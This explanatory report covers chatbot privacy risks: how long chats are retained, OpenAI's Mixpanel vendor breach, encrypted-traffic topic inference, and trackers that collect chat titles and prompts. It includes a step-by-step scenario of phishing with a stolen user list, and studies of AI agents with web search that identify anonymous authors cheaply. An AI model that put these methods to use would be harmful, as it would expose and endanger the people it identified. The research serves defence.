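Zero data retention applies only to content, and OpenAI still has to know who the customer is and how much to charge. It also doesn't cover the customer's own records, so a company like Codeway could buy access to a model on these terms and still leave every conversation in an open database of its own. Dana cannot get zero data retention on her consumer account, and if she uses another company's app, she may have no way of knowing whether that company has it. A supplier can also break the promise, as happened in one of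 the cases from autumn 2026.

### The arithmetic of retention

A simple formula gives the number of records that a company and its suppliers hold at any time:

records held = records per day × days kept × copies

Suppose a chatbot receives one million chats a day and stores each one in its main database, in a backup and at an analytics firm. If it keeps them for 30 days, there are 90 million copies for someone to steal or demand. Keeping them for five years raises that to about 5.5 billion, roughly 61 times as many.

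The larger total takes time to build up. For the first 30 days, the two policies produce the same number of records because neither has deleted anything. The first chats under Anthropic's new terms were about 15 months old in early December 2026 and will reach five years in August 2030. A theft from such a store in 2030 could therefore be much worse than one in 2026, even if the company's security and number of users stayed the same.

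The formula also assumes that the company deletes every copy on the same day. If it doesn't, each copy's retention period has to be counted separately. If the main database and the backup keep chats for 30 days but the analytics firm keeps them for a year, the total is 425 million records, 365 million of them at the analytics firm. Cutting the main database's period from 30 days to seven would reduce the total by only 5%, while making the analytics firm delete its copies after 30 days would reduce it by 79%. A company that advertises a short retention period for its own database may therefore have addressed only a small part of the total.

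Even a correct total is a poor measure of harm, because it counts a request for a soup recipe the same as Dana's medical letter. It also doesn't reflect how well the company protects the records. Five years of encrypted chats that few staff can open may be safer than a week of chats on a public server.

The number of records per person matters too. Sixty people's chats from one month and one person's chats from five years might make equally large files, but the second could document an illness, a divorce and two jobs. Some information loses its value to a thief with age, such as a login cookie that may expire within days, but a diagnosis can embarrass someone for life.

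### Reasons to keep chats and reasons to delete them

The best safety argument for keeping logs is that some abuse becomes visible only over several weeks. A romance fraudster might ask a chatbot for a warm message to a widower, two weeks later for an excuse for missing a visit, and three weeks after that for help wording a loan request. An honest person could make any one of these requests, but an investigator who saw all three might recognise the fraud. Under a strict 30-day limit, the first request would be deleted before the last arrived.

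Anthropic's five-year retention period is poorly suited to catching patient fraudsters, since they can opt out of training and keep the 30-day period. It is more useful for improving the software that detects abuse, which can learn from the chats of users who agreed to training. To catch patient fraudsters, a company would do better to keep the chats of suspicious accounts for longer and delete everyone else's. Keeping only the safety scores would expose less, but no one could then check whether the scores were right.

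Logs are also evidence, and each side in the copyright case has wanted to rely on them at some point. If a company closes a user's account for fraud, the user may need the chats to prove that the company misread them. The argument for keeping old conversations for training depends mostly on whether a model can learn anything from them that it can't learn from recent ones. A company with millions of users gets plenty of new examples every day, so the value of a four-year-old chat is less obvious.

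Supporters of early deletion cite data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect and keep only what it needs. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, used this principle to criticise OpenAI's privacy defence in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, saying, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data." Kriger has a point, because the 20 million chats existed only because OpenAI had kept them. But OpenAI keeps chats partly so that users can return to them, which many people want.

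OpenAI made a good argument for deletion when it objected to the preservation order. People discuss private matters more freely if they know they can erase them afterwards, and an order that cancels the erasure takes that assurance away. But a company cannot rely on its deletion policy once someone sues it, because US litigants must preserve relevant evidence, so deletion protects users most reliably when it happens before any dispute begins. The publishers argue that OpenAI should have suspended its routine deletions in December 2023. OpenAI replies that it told the Times about its practices in February 2024 and heard no objection for ten months.

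The same is true of the police demands that OpenAI is receiving in growing numbers. A warrant can reach only data that exists when it arrives. If Dana had deleted her chat two months earlier, OpenAI would normally have nothing to hand over. OpenAI could still hand over a chat she had left in her history, however old, or one she deleted after the police had asked it to preserve her data.

The police may be able to obtain chats that OpenAI set aside in 2025, including those users deleted that summer, long after the usual 30-day retention period. OpenAI says it can use these chats only to meet legal obligations, and a valid warrant creates one. The police request data on far fewer people than the publishers' sample covered, but the chats they receive have names attached.

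## November 2025: the breach at OpenAI's analytics vendor

In November 2025, an attacker stole a list of OpenAI users from Mixpanel, an analytics firm that measured how people used one of OpenAI's websites. The list included users' names and email addresses, but no chats or passwords. Mixpanel did not need the names or email addresses to measure website use, and they would help a criminal send users convincing fake messages from OpenAI.

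### From a text message to a stolen list

OpenAI had put Mixpanel's code on platform.openai.com, where developers manage their API access. Mixpanel's software tracks metrics such as how many customers return and how well an app performs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025).

The attack began with smishing, or phishing by text message, in which the sender tries to get a login or other access by posing as someone the target trusts. Mixpanel says in *Our response to a recent security incident* that it detected the campaign on 8 November, but it does not describe the messages or explain how they led to the data. Afterward, it reset every employee's password, ended active sessions, replaced compromised logins and examined its records of sign-ins and exports. These steps would make sense if the attacker had tricked someone into giving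 up a login and then used the function that lets customers export their own data.

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives a slightly later date, 9 November, for when Mixpanel learned that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel may have noticed the text messages a day before it discovered the export. Neither company has said exactly when the export happened.

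Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it gave OpenAI a copy of the affected dataset. OpenAI announced the breach the next day and began notifying the people and organisations involved. Mixpanel published its own notice on 27 November, according to The Record.

The people on the list therefore had no public warning for 17 days after Mixpanel discovered the theft. OpenAI could not tell exactly whom to notify until it had the dataset. But it knew what kinds of data it had sent Mixpanel, so it could have issued a general warning as soon as it heard about the investigation. The date it heard is not public.

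Neither company said how many people were on the list. Mixpanel said only that the breach had affected a "limited number" of its customers. Another affected customer was CoinTracker, a cryptocurrency tax service, according to KBY Technologies' *Mixpanel Breach*.

### What the list contained and what Mixpanel needed

The stolen data may have included each person's name, email address, approximate location (city, state and country), operating system, browser, referring websites, and user or organisation ID. OpenAI says the attacker got no other data, including no chats, prompts, responses, API requests, API usage data, passwords, API keys, payment details or government identity documents. The dataset also contained no session or authentication tokens.

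OpenAI later corrected its account of who was affected. Its original announcement, which OODA Loop's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* reproduces, said "Users of ChatGPT and other products were not impacted." On 19 December OpenAI added that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, who had submitted help centre tickets or been logged in to the developer site. If Dana had once asked the help centre about a bill, she could have been among them.

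OpenAI says it identified and notified these ChatGPT users at the same time as everyone else. But for more than three weeks, its public statement contradicted the emails it had sent them. A cautious recipient who checked OpenAI's website could reasonably have concluded that the email was fake.

Mixpanel had names and email addresses because OpenAI had configured the software to send them. Lazzaroni (2026) explains in *Mixpanel* that the software can link a user's actions to an individual profile and keep a history of them, but each company using it decides what to put in the profile. OpenAI says it used Mixpanel to understand how people used its products and to improve them, which does not explain why it needed to send names. The most likely reason is convenience, since an employee investigating a complaint can find a customer more quickly by name than by code.

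Suppose 1,000 developers open the page for creating an API key, 600 create one, and 300 of those return the following week. Mixpanel can produce these figures from a stable code for each developer. The table shows how OpenAI could have reduced the data in each field without losing much of the measurement.

| Field | Use in measuring the site | Less revealing alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Name | None | Leave it out |
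| Email address | Little, except to compare types of customer | A label such as "business" or "university", added before sending |
| City, state and country | Shows where use is growing | Country only |
| Operating system and browser | Helps explain why a page fails for some visitors | Keep, without the exact version |
| Referring website | Shows which sites bring in visitors | The site's domain, without the full page address |
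| User and organisation IDs | Link one person's visits and group colleagues together | Codes that OpenAI uses only with Mixpanel |

OpenAI could make each code by combining the user ID with a secret key, which it would never give Mixpanel, and then hashing the result. A hash function is a public formula that turns its input into a fixed string of characters. The same person would always get the same code, but a thief who stole the codes could not work out whose they were from the codes alone. Hashing email addresses without a key would be less safe, because a thief could put millions of known addresses through the same formula and look for matches.

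With these changes, the attacker would have had codes, countries and browsers, but no contact addresses. Some organisations say they take similar steps. Lazzaroni reports that Doctrine, a French legal research service, says it replaces direct identifiers in the behavioural data it sends to Mixpanel, and that a French family benefits office says it uses Mixpanel only with anonymised data from its app.

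The help centre needed people's email addresses to reply to them, so OpenAI had a reason to give the addresses to whoever ran the help desk, but not to the firm that counted page visits.

### How a phisher could use the list

Suppose Marcus Hale, also invented, manages the OpenAI developer account at Dana's hospital and is on the stolen list. A phisher wants his login or one of the hospital's API keys, either of which could let the phisher run models at the hospital's expense.

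A phisher can use the stolen list to find people with something to steal. If one office worker in 200 had an OpenAI developer account, someone sending fake OpenAI notices to random work addresses would have to send a great many to reach enough account holders, and spam filters could spot the campaign more easily. Nearly everyone on the list had used OpenAI's developer site or contacted its help centre, so a much smaller campaign could work.

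The phisher can then choose the most promising targets. Marcus's email address shows that he works for a hospital. If 11 other people on the list share his organisation ID, the phisher also knows these colleagues' names and can guess that the hospital makes serious use of the API.

The remaining fields help make the message convincing. It could greet Marcus by name, quote the hospital's organisation ID and warn him that someone had just signed in from a Mac in Chicago instead of his usual Windows computer in Columbus. It could arrive at nine on a weekday morning, Ohio time, with a link to a copy of OpenAI's login page. The organisation ID would be especially persuasive because Marcus could check it against his account settings, but a match would prove only that the sender had seen the ID somewhere.

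OpenAI's announcement also gave phishers a believable reason to email users, who now expected messages about the breach. A fake email could ask Marcus to replace his API key through a link. He could have spotted it if he had read the real announcement, which said that users did not need to change their passwords or keys.

OpenAI warned users about such messages and told them to check that emails came from an official OpenAI domain. It said it never asks for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat. It also recommended multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. This would protect Marcus's account if he gave away only his password, but it wouldn't help if he pasted an API key into a fake form, because software can use a key without a second check. A fake login page can also ask for a one-time code and pass it to the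 real site before it expires. Passkeys and hardware security keys are safer because they work only with the web address where the user registered them.

Phishers also use the telephone. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that, starting in May 2025, a criminal group called ShinyHunters phoned targets and tricked them into connecting a malicious app to their employers' Salesforce accounts, which hold customer records. A list of people's names, employers and software would help with such calls, but there is no evidence that the group used OpenAI's list for this.

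No one has publicly documented an attack that used the OpenAI data. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of any effect outside Mixpanel's systems and would keep watching for misuse. This is only mildly reassuring, because phishing victims rarely find out where the sender got their details. Many of the names and email addresses have probably also appeared in other leaks, so even a careful investigator might not be able to trace an attack to this one.

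ShinyHunters tried to extort Pornhub, a former Mixpanel customer, using the search and viewing histories of its paying users, but the data's connection to the November breach is disputed. According to Security Affairs' *Pornhub targeted in extortion attempt following Mixpanel breach exposing user activity*, Mixpanel did not believe the data came from that breach, and said it was last accessed in 2023, by a legitimate account belonging to an employee of Pornhub's parent company. Pornhub had not worked with Mixpanel since 2021, so by Mixpanel's own statement the data was still accessible about two years after they stopped working together.

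### OpenAI's openness and its decision to share

There is a good case that the leak was limited and that OpenAI handled it openly. The attacker did not get the most sensitive data, and OpenAI published a list of the affected fields the day after it received the dataset. *The Breachies 2025* (2025), a list of mock awards from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gave Mixpanel the "Say Something Without Saying Anything Award" for its uninformative notice. EFF noted that OpenAI had disclosed critical details that Mixpanel left out.

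But EFF's article also supports a harsher view, that OpenAI should not have shared so much data. EFF has long warned that sending personal data to outside firms, even those unconnected to advertising, gives attackers more places to find it. It also argues that data minimisation would make many breaches far less harmful.

The harsher view is more useful for preventing the next breach. OpenAI was mostly open about the theft, apart from its mistake about ChatGPT users, but that could only help people after their data was stolen. If OpenAI had left out names and email addresses when it set up Mixpanel, the thief would have had little to use against anyone.

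OpenAI's remedies focused mainly on its suppliers' security. It removed Mixpanel from its live services and stopped using the company. It began wider security reviews of its other suppliers and said it was raising the requirements they must meet. These measures may make another theft less likely, but they do not reduce the data a thief would get. OpenAI did not announce any new limit on the personal data it sends to suppliers, or say whether Mixpanel had deleted the rest of its OpenAI data.

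A second breach at Mixpanel a year later showed the limits of relying on a supplier's security. On 26 November 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in open-source software that Mixpanel's web application used for uploading media files. Mixpanel noticed suspicious activity on 30 November, found and fixed the flaw the next day, and began notifying affected customers on 4 December. As of 6 December, it had not said how many customers were affected or whether the attackers took any data, according to KBY Technologies and Lazzaroni.

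The two breaches had different causes, so better protection against phishing would not have prevented the second. Sending Mixpanel less personal data would have limited the possible harm from both. OpenAI's decision to leave Mixpanel should have kept any newer records of its users out of the second breach, but more than 29,000 companies use the service, according to Lazzaroni.

### Stolen access at Salesloft

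Three months before the OpenAI theft, a breach at another supplier, Salesloft, had given attackers a more direct way into companies' systems. Salesloft sells Drift, a chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift connects to a company's other systems, such as its Salesforce records or email, to save enquiries and pass them to sales staff. The company approves the connection once, and Drift receives an access token that lets it reconnect without a password.

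In August 2025, attackers stole such tokens and used them to get into the systems of Drift's customers. They did not need to trick the customers' employees or get past multi-factor authentication, because an employee had already signed in and approved the connection. In those systems, the attackers' activity looked like Drift's normal work.

Elastic, a search software company that used Drift, began checking its systems after Salesloft disclosed the breach, although nobody had told it that it was affected. It found that its Salesforce records were safe but that the breach had exposed one email account, which it had connected to Drift's email feature.

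The thief who took OpenAI's list from Mixpanel would still have had to deceive someone like Marcus to get any further. But a company can cancel a stolen token within minutes of learning about the theft. Mixpanel took this precaution in December 2026, when it cut off outside apps that customers had connected to their accounts and disabled one method of exporting data. OpenAI could do nothing similar for the people on the 2025 list, whose names and email addresses will remain useful to phishers for years.

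## Winter 2025–26: identifying people from metadata and unlabelled chats

Companies that collect or share usage data often reassure people by saying that they passed on only metadata or that they removed names from the text. Research published between late 2025 and autumn 2026 gives good reasons to doubt both assurances, although some of its most alarming figures are projections. In laboratory tests, someone who could see only the size and timing of encrypted data could often tell whether a chat was about a chosen topic. Language models with web search also worked out who had written some texts that contained no names, usually for a few dollars or less.

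### Topics from encrypted traffic

Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, and many services send each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the letters in a token but adds only a fixed amount to its length. Someone watching the connection therefore sees packets (small units of data) whose sizes and timing reflect the hidden text.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, worked out the length of each token from packet sizes, then had a language model guess sentences that fitted the sequence of lengths. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's replies and inferred the topic of 55%. They demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

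A service can obscure token lengths by sending several tokens at once. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could still recognise the topic of a user's question. They chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version to each chatbot model 100 times, and also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and times, and tested them on 20 versions held back from training.

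McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Their score combines precision (the share of flagged chats that are on the topic) with recall (the share of chats on the topic that are flagged), so a perfect attack would score 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% against 17 of the models. The attacks worked less well against Google's and Amazon's models, scoring between 71% and 84%.

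The observer in this attack is someone on the network. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, gives as examples a state agency at the internet provider and a person on the same Wi-Fi. A supplier that receives conversation titles from the AI company can read what Dana asked about without analysing any packets. The two risks need different remedies, because OpenAI's decision to drop Mixpanel did not stop an observer on Dana's Wi-Fi, and disguising packet sizes does not change the records that suppliers receive.

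### How many alarms would be correct

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how the attack would perform if only one chat in 10,000 concerned the watched topic. For 17 models, they projected that it would catch between 5% and 20% of the target chats with 100% precision. Microsoft described this as "no false alarms", but cautioned that results would depend on real traffic.

The caveat matters because when a topic is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an internet provider watches a million chats, of which 100 concern the topic. Its classifier catches half of those and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. The provider gets 50 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 5% are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 20,000 of the other chats.

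The experiment was too small to measure error rates that low. The published figures are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated chats per model, a fifth of the Quora questions. In a test of that size, a single false alarm cuts the projected precision of a classifier that catches half the target chats from 100% to 10.5%, the exact figure reported for four of the models. A classifier that wrongly flagged one chat in 5,000 would probably pass such a test without a mistake, yet four-fifths of its alarms would be wrong in the provider's million chats. McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative reading of these projections.

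On the other hand, the tests covered only single questions. An observer who sees several suspicious chats from the same person can be more confident than after seeing just one. The attack also kept improving with more training data, which a government or internet provider could collect in much larger amounts.

### The providers' fixes

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a reply, so that the size of a packet no longer matches the token inside. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

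When the researchers tested this kind of padding on a model hosted by Microsoft, the attack's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. But when the topic is rare, even a small fall in the score can greatly reduce the attack's precision. Four models that scored between 90% and 94% before the fixes had a projected precision of 2.3% or less if the observer tried to catch a tenth of the target chats. These projections are as rough as the ones that reached 100%, but they make plausible Microsoft's claim that its fix reduces the attack to a level that is no longer a practical risk.

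McDonald and Bar Or tried two other defences, sending tokens in groups of five and mixing in fake packets. On the model they used for the comparison, each lowered the score about as much as padding did. Fake packets keep replies fast, but they typically double or triple the traffic. Microsoft recommends that users avoid very sensitive topics on untrusted networks or use a VPN, a service that first sends traffic through an encrypted connection to another company. A VPN would hide Dana's chatbot traffic from others on her Wi-Fi, but she would have to trust the VPN company.

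*NetEcho* (2025) describes a way to recover the approximate wording of replies from network traffic, although users' prompts were harder to recover. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sorted encrypted chats into six categories, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. They also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy. But they ran open models on their own machines, and the observer already had labelled examples of every category, so the results do not show how well the commercial providers' fixes work.

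### Naming the authors of unlabelled text

Removing someone's name from a text does not remove the details they gave about their life. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) found that language models could infer personal traits from ordinary writing, and that common anonymisation methods did not prevent this. Traits such as location, occupation and income may together fit thousands of people. By 2026, researchers were giving models web search and asking them to identify the specific person.

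In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned published work. A language model with web search found the publication for six of these 24. Some were theses, which have one author, so they identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

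Some of the scientists had reason to care about being identified, because they had admitted doubts about their technical skills or criticised colleagues. Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But its AI interviewer had assured people in the general workforce interviews that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

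In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities could be checked because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, the researchers asked the agent to find each person on the web. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and gave no name for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

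They also built a method for matching people across two large sets of accounts. A language model summarises each person's posts, a search finds the most similar summaries in the other set, and a model then picks the most likely match and rates its confidence. The attacker can keep only the most confident matches. The table compares this method with an older statistical one, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings. Both had to reach 99% precision, so at most one match in 100 could be wrong.

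| Accounts matched | Candidates searched | Correctly matched by language models | Correctly matched by the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users' comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | About a third | Almost none |
| Film fans' posts in different Reddit communities | 9,781 | 2.8% | None |

The film fans were hard to match because the method used only their film reviews, and many had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, the method found 3.1% of those people, but 48.1% of people who had mentioned at least ten films in both. The Hacker News users were probably easier to find than most, since they had chosen to reveal who they were.

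Lermen and colleagues projected that the method would find about 35% of Reddit users among a million candidates, at 90% precision. They also projected that it would find at least 9% of matches at that precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. The second projection has the same weakness as Whisper Leak's, because it depends on an error rate too low to measure with the 5,000 accounts the researchers tested. To reach 90% precision with so few matches, the method could wrongly name someone for only about one unmatched account in a million.

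### Whether masking details helps

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews through a model with web search. The model consistently named the same person across repeated runs for 43 of the interviews, or 3.4%. Wen and Li could not confirm these matches because no one outside Anthropic has a list of the participants' names. To test models against known answers, they generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people. The best models named 47% to 48% of these people. Three models that anyone can download named between 15% and 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

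They then tested defences on 143 of the artificial interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. Masking names with standard software reduced the models' average accuracy only from 75% to 62%, and at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Even without a name, a job description combined with a project and a date could be enough to identify someone.

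Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, reducing average accuracy to 34%. Some models treated the contradictions as transcription mistakes and still named the right person. False details would also make the text useless for many purposes, including as evidence in court.

Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced accuracy to 22%, the largest fall in the experiment. But in 37% of the cases where a model gave no name, the correct name had already appeared in its search results. Someone who runs a downloaded model can also leave the instruction out.

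### What this means for de-identified chat logs

An interview is easier to trace to a person than most chats, because the interviewer asks people about their work. Many chats contain only a few dozen words from the user and nothing personal. However, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong et al., 2026) points out that a chatbot's follow-up questions can draw out more and more detail. If Dana mentions that she has been ill, the chatbot may ask how long she has worked at the hospital and when she plans to return.

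Ko and colleagues tried to identify people from real ChatGPT logs. They picked 30 privacy-relevant conversations from 1,916, masked names, email addresses and file paths, and gave them all to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named one person by combining clues about that person's location, employer, research and career dates. The researchers could check the answer because the logs came from a group of at most 12 people they knew. This proves that people can be identified from real chats, but one success in such a small group cannot show how often it would happen elsewhere.

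There is much more evidence on linking chats to each other. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI company could recognise a customer who had started using its model anonymously through another service. Using real conversations from WildChat (general chats) and SWE-Chat (programmers working with AI agents), they compared each user's newest chats with older chats whose authors the attacker, here the AI company, already knew.

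The attack correctly linked at least one new chat for 50% to 75% of the known programmers and up to about 10% of the known WildChat users. At that setting, it also wrongly matched at least one chat from 10% of the people it had no earlier chats from. The programmer results come from only about 30 people, who may have been easier to recognise because programmers often return to the same project. Rewriting the chats to disguise style and remove identifying details made almost no difference.

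A link of this kind leads to a name only if the attacker also has chats with names attached. The AI company has such chats, and a thief who had stolen records from two places might too. A stranger with only the de-identified chats would have to search the web, as in the experiment by Ko and colleagues.

None of these studies identified large numbers of people from ordinary chats. Their success rates with interviews or forum posts therefore don't necessarily apply to the 20 million chats that OpenAI had to give the news publishers, or to the stolen transcripts that Notion, a maker of workplace software, called "unattributable" in autumn 2026. But removing names and account numbers from such collections does not guarantee that nobody can identify the people in them.

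A stable code for each user would have made OpenAI's data at Mixpanel safer, but it is riskier when attached to the text of chats. Because it links each person's chats, it would help an attacker combine a job mentioned in one with a town from another and an illness from a third. A company that releases chats for research could reduce this risk by giving each chat its own random code, if the researchers don't need to follow individual users.

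### Extortion, stalking and state surveillance

A thief who wants to use de-identified chats for extortion first has to identify the people who wrote them. That used to take hours of work per person, so it was rarely worthwhile unless the target was rich or famous. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, searching for 1,000 people would cost between $1,000 and $4,000. Most searches might fail, but the thief could pursue only the high-confidence matches. A wrong match would do the thief very little harm, but the person it named might receive threats about someone else's illness or affair.

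Stalkers usually know who their victim is and want to find out what that person says under another name. The test that started with LinkedIn profiles and looked for Hacker News accounts resembles this situation. Stalkers may also know things that are not online, and the experiments did not measure the effect of such knowledge. In the tests by Wen and Li, the models confidently and correctly named about half of the professors on average but only 6% of the actors, probably because a professor's publications are distinctive and easy to search. Dana has no publications, so a stranger's AI agent might never find her. But her hospital's personnel office knows who in payroll is on sick leave, and could recognise her unlabelled chat without AI.

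A government can use both kinds of method. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could link dissidents' and journalists' pseudonymous accounts to their real names. A government that controls an internet provider already knows which customer is using each connection, so it only has to infer the topic of the chat. Microsoft lists protests, banned material, elections and journalism as topics an oppressive government might watch for.

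False alarms would offer only limited protection against such a government. In the example of a million chats, the classifier produced a list of 1,050, most of them innocent. The list would be poor evidence in a fair trial, but short enough for the police to investigate everyone on it.

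## Spring 2026: what trackers on chatbot sites were found to collect

In spring 2026, three research teams recorded what popular chatbot sites sent to third-party trackers and other outside companies. All three found that trackers received conversation titles, and on some sites trackers also received users' exact words and email addresses. The researchers could see what left the browser, but not what the recipients did with it.

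### Why ordinary trackers capture chats

A website owner who wants to count visits adds a tag, a short piece of code from a tracker company. When a visitor opens a page, the tag sends the company a report called a page view, which usually includes the page's address and title. On a shop's website, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes", so the report reveals little.

A chatbot site gives each chat its own page and uses the conversation title as the page title, so a title such as "Fired during medical leave" appears in the user's browser tab. The tracker's tag then sends that title to the tracker company in the page-title field. The tag does this with its ordinary settings, without being set up to collect conversations.

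In *Penny for Your Prompts*, released in October 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) traced how each tracker obtained the text. They tested nine general-purpose chatbots they already knew leaked titles or prompts, using a modified browser that logs what every script on a page reads and sends.

| What the script reads | Trackers that did this | What it captured |
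|---|---|---|
| document.title, the browser's record of the page title | Google Analytics, Microsoft Clarity, Amplitude, TikTok, X and others | The conversation title, on eight of the nine sites |
| The title element in the page's code | Meta, TikTok | The same title, by another route |
| The page address | Google Ads | On You.com, the whole prompt, because the site puts it in the address |
| All the text on the page, including text boxes | Microsoft Clarity | The title, the visible conversation and the prompt |
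| The text and labels of whatever the user clicks | Amplitude, Sentry | On Manus, the title of a chat the user opens from the sidebar |

Trackers can collect chat data by several routes, so closing one may not be enough. If a site called every chat "New chat", the first two routes would reveal nothing, but Clarity, a session replay tool, would still copy the conversation from the page. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, Clarity captured the prompt from the text box before the service had generated a title.

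An ordinary website loads a new page when the visitor follows a link, but a chatbot site usually loads once and then swaps chats on the same page. Tags therefore treat each switch as a new page view. When Dana opens an old chat, its title replaces the previous one and the tag sends another report. She could trigger another report about her medical leave months later by rereading the answer.

When the researchers opened an existing chat, all nine sites sent its title to a third party. Only six sent the title or prompt as soon as the researchers submitted a question. On the other three (QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn), the tags sent their first report before the title was ready, so a test that stopped after one answer could have missed the leak.

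Scrolling or clicking elsewhere on the page mostly sent the same information to the same companies again. Deleting a chat leaked data only on Writesonic, which sent the deleted chat's title to Google Analytics.

### One sensitive question on 20 chatbots

Jazlan and colleagues first released their study on 30 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *your ai chatbot may be sharing your prompts with ad networks*. They opened a new account on each of 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me", which involves both health and location, and recorded the traffic until the chatbot finished answering. They then decompressed the traffic where necessary and searched it for the prompt, the chat's title and web address, and the user's name and email address, including hashed versions.

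The researchers found that 17 of the 20 chatbots shared data with at least one third party. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, which belongs to the search company DuckDuckGo. Gemini did send its page titles to Google Analytics, but they did not count a company's own services as third parties.

Fifteen chatbots sent chat addresses or identifiers to a total of 29 advertising, analytics or social media destinations. The 15 include Gemini, whose data stayed within Google. An address shows when two reports concern the same conversation, though it usually contains no words from the chat. With some chatbots, anyone who has the address can open the chat.

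Three chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent the text of conversations to Clarity, Microsoft's session replay tool. Microsoft received the question about pregnancy tests and readable parts of the answers, such as ChatOn's advice that most pharmacies sell them. It also received the user's name and email address, because the sites displayed them on the page. Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, also uses Clarity, but its recordings contained codes for the messages and their order, with no readable text. A company can therefore run a session replay tool on a chatbot without collecting what people say.

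Features unrelated to measuring visits also leaked data. Genspark answered a question with a Google map and sent Google the user's exact words in the request for it. Mistral's Le Chat and Claude use a help widget from Intercom, a customer support company. The widget sent Intercom the user's name and email address when the page loaded, even if the user never opened it.

Seven of the chatbots offered a private or temporary mode. The researchers repeated the test in those modes and found that none of the content or identity information they were looking for reached third parties. Five of the seven still contacted third parties, but only Google, the monitoring firm Datadog and the map provider Mapbox.

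This is good evidence that private modes reduce tracking, although it comes from one prompt per service. The researchers started recording only after opening the private chat, so they would have missed anything the site sent as it first loaded. None of the three chatbots that sent conversation text to Clarity had a private mode to test. The notices users see when they open a private chat mostly cover storage and training, so a company could later add trackers to this mode without contradicting them.

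### Repeated visits to 42 platforms

Bekos and colleagues studied 25 general-purpose chatbots and 17 specialised ones for education, health or law. Between 6 and 20 May 2026 they created accounts, asked two questions in separate chats and then moved between the chats. They asked the general-purpose chatbots about the weather and about dentists in a particular neighbourhood. They asked the specialised chatbots an ordinary question and a sensitive one, for example about immigration status.

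The researchers found that 21 of the 42 platforms sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent prompts word for word. General-purpose services made up 13 of the 21 that sent titles and four of the nine that sent prompts.

Google received over 40% of all tracker traffic from the general-purpose chatbots, and Meta received 8.3%. Together with Microsoft and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, they received more than 70%. Google and Meta also received the most requests containing a title or prompt, about 230 and 55 respectively, in each case from eight platforms. A user who switches to a rival chatbot to avoid a tracker could therefore find the same company collecting data there.

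The number of requests is a poor measure of harm, however. Each time the researchers asked You.com a question, the site sent Google an average of 92 requests containing the prompt, but Google would learn the topic from the first. A single request from a therapy app could reveal more than 92 requests containing a question about the weather.

The results for health and legal chatbots were mixed. Only one of the seven health services, the companion mode of a search tool called iAsk, sent titles or prompts to trackers. What it leaked was sensitive, and Bekos and colleagues give the example of a prompt that began "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately". The health service that leaked email addresses sent them as unhashed plain text.

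Two of the four legal services, AI Lawyer and TheLawGPT, sent titles. According to the paper, legal chatbots also sent prompts about a user's immigration status, but its results table lists only titles for these two. The difference may matter little to users, since a title can reveal immigration status as clearly as a prompt. The other five specialised services that leaked were education tools, so the study gives little reason to think that health chatbots are worse than others. Seven health services and four legal ones are also too few to represent either market.

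### From a prompt to a named profile

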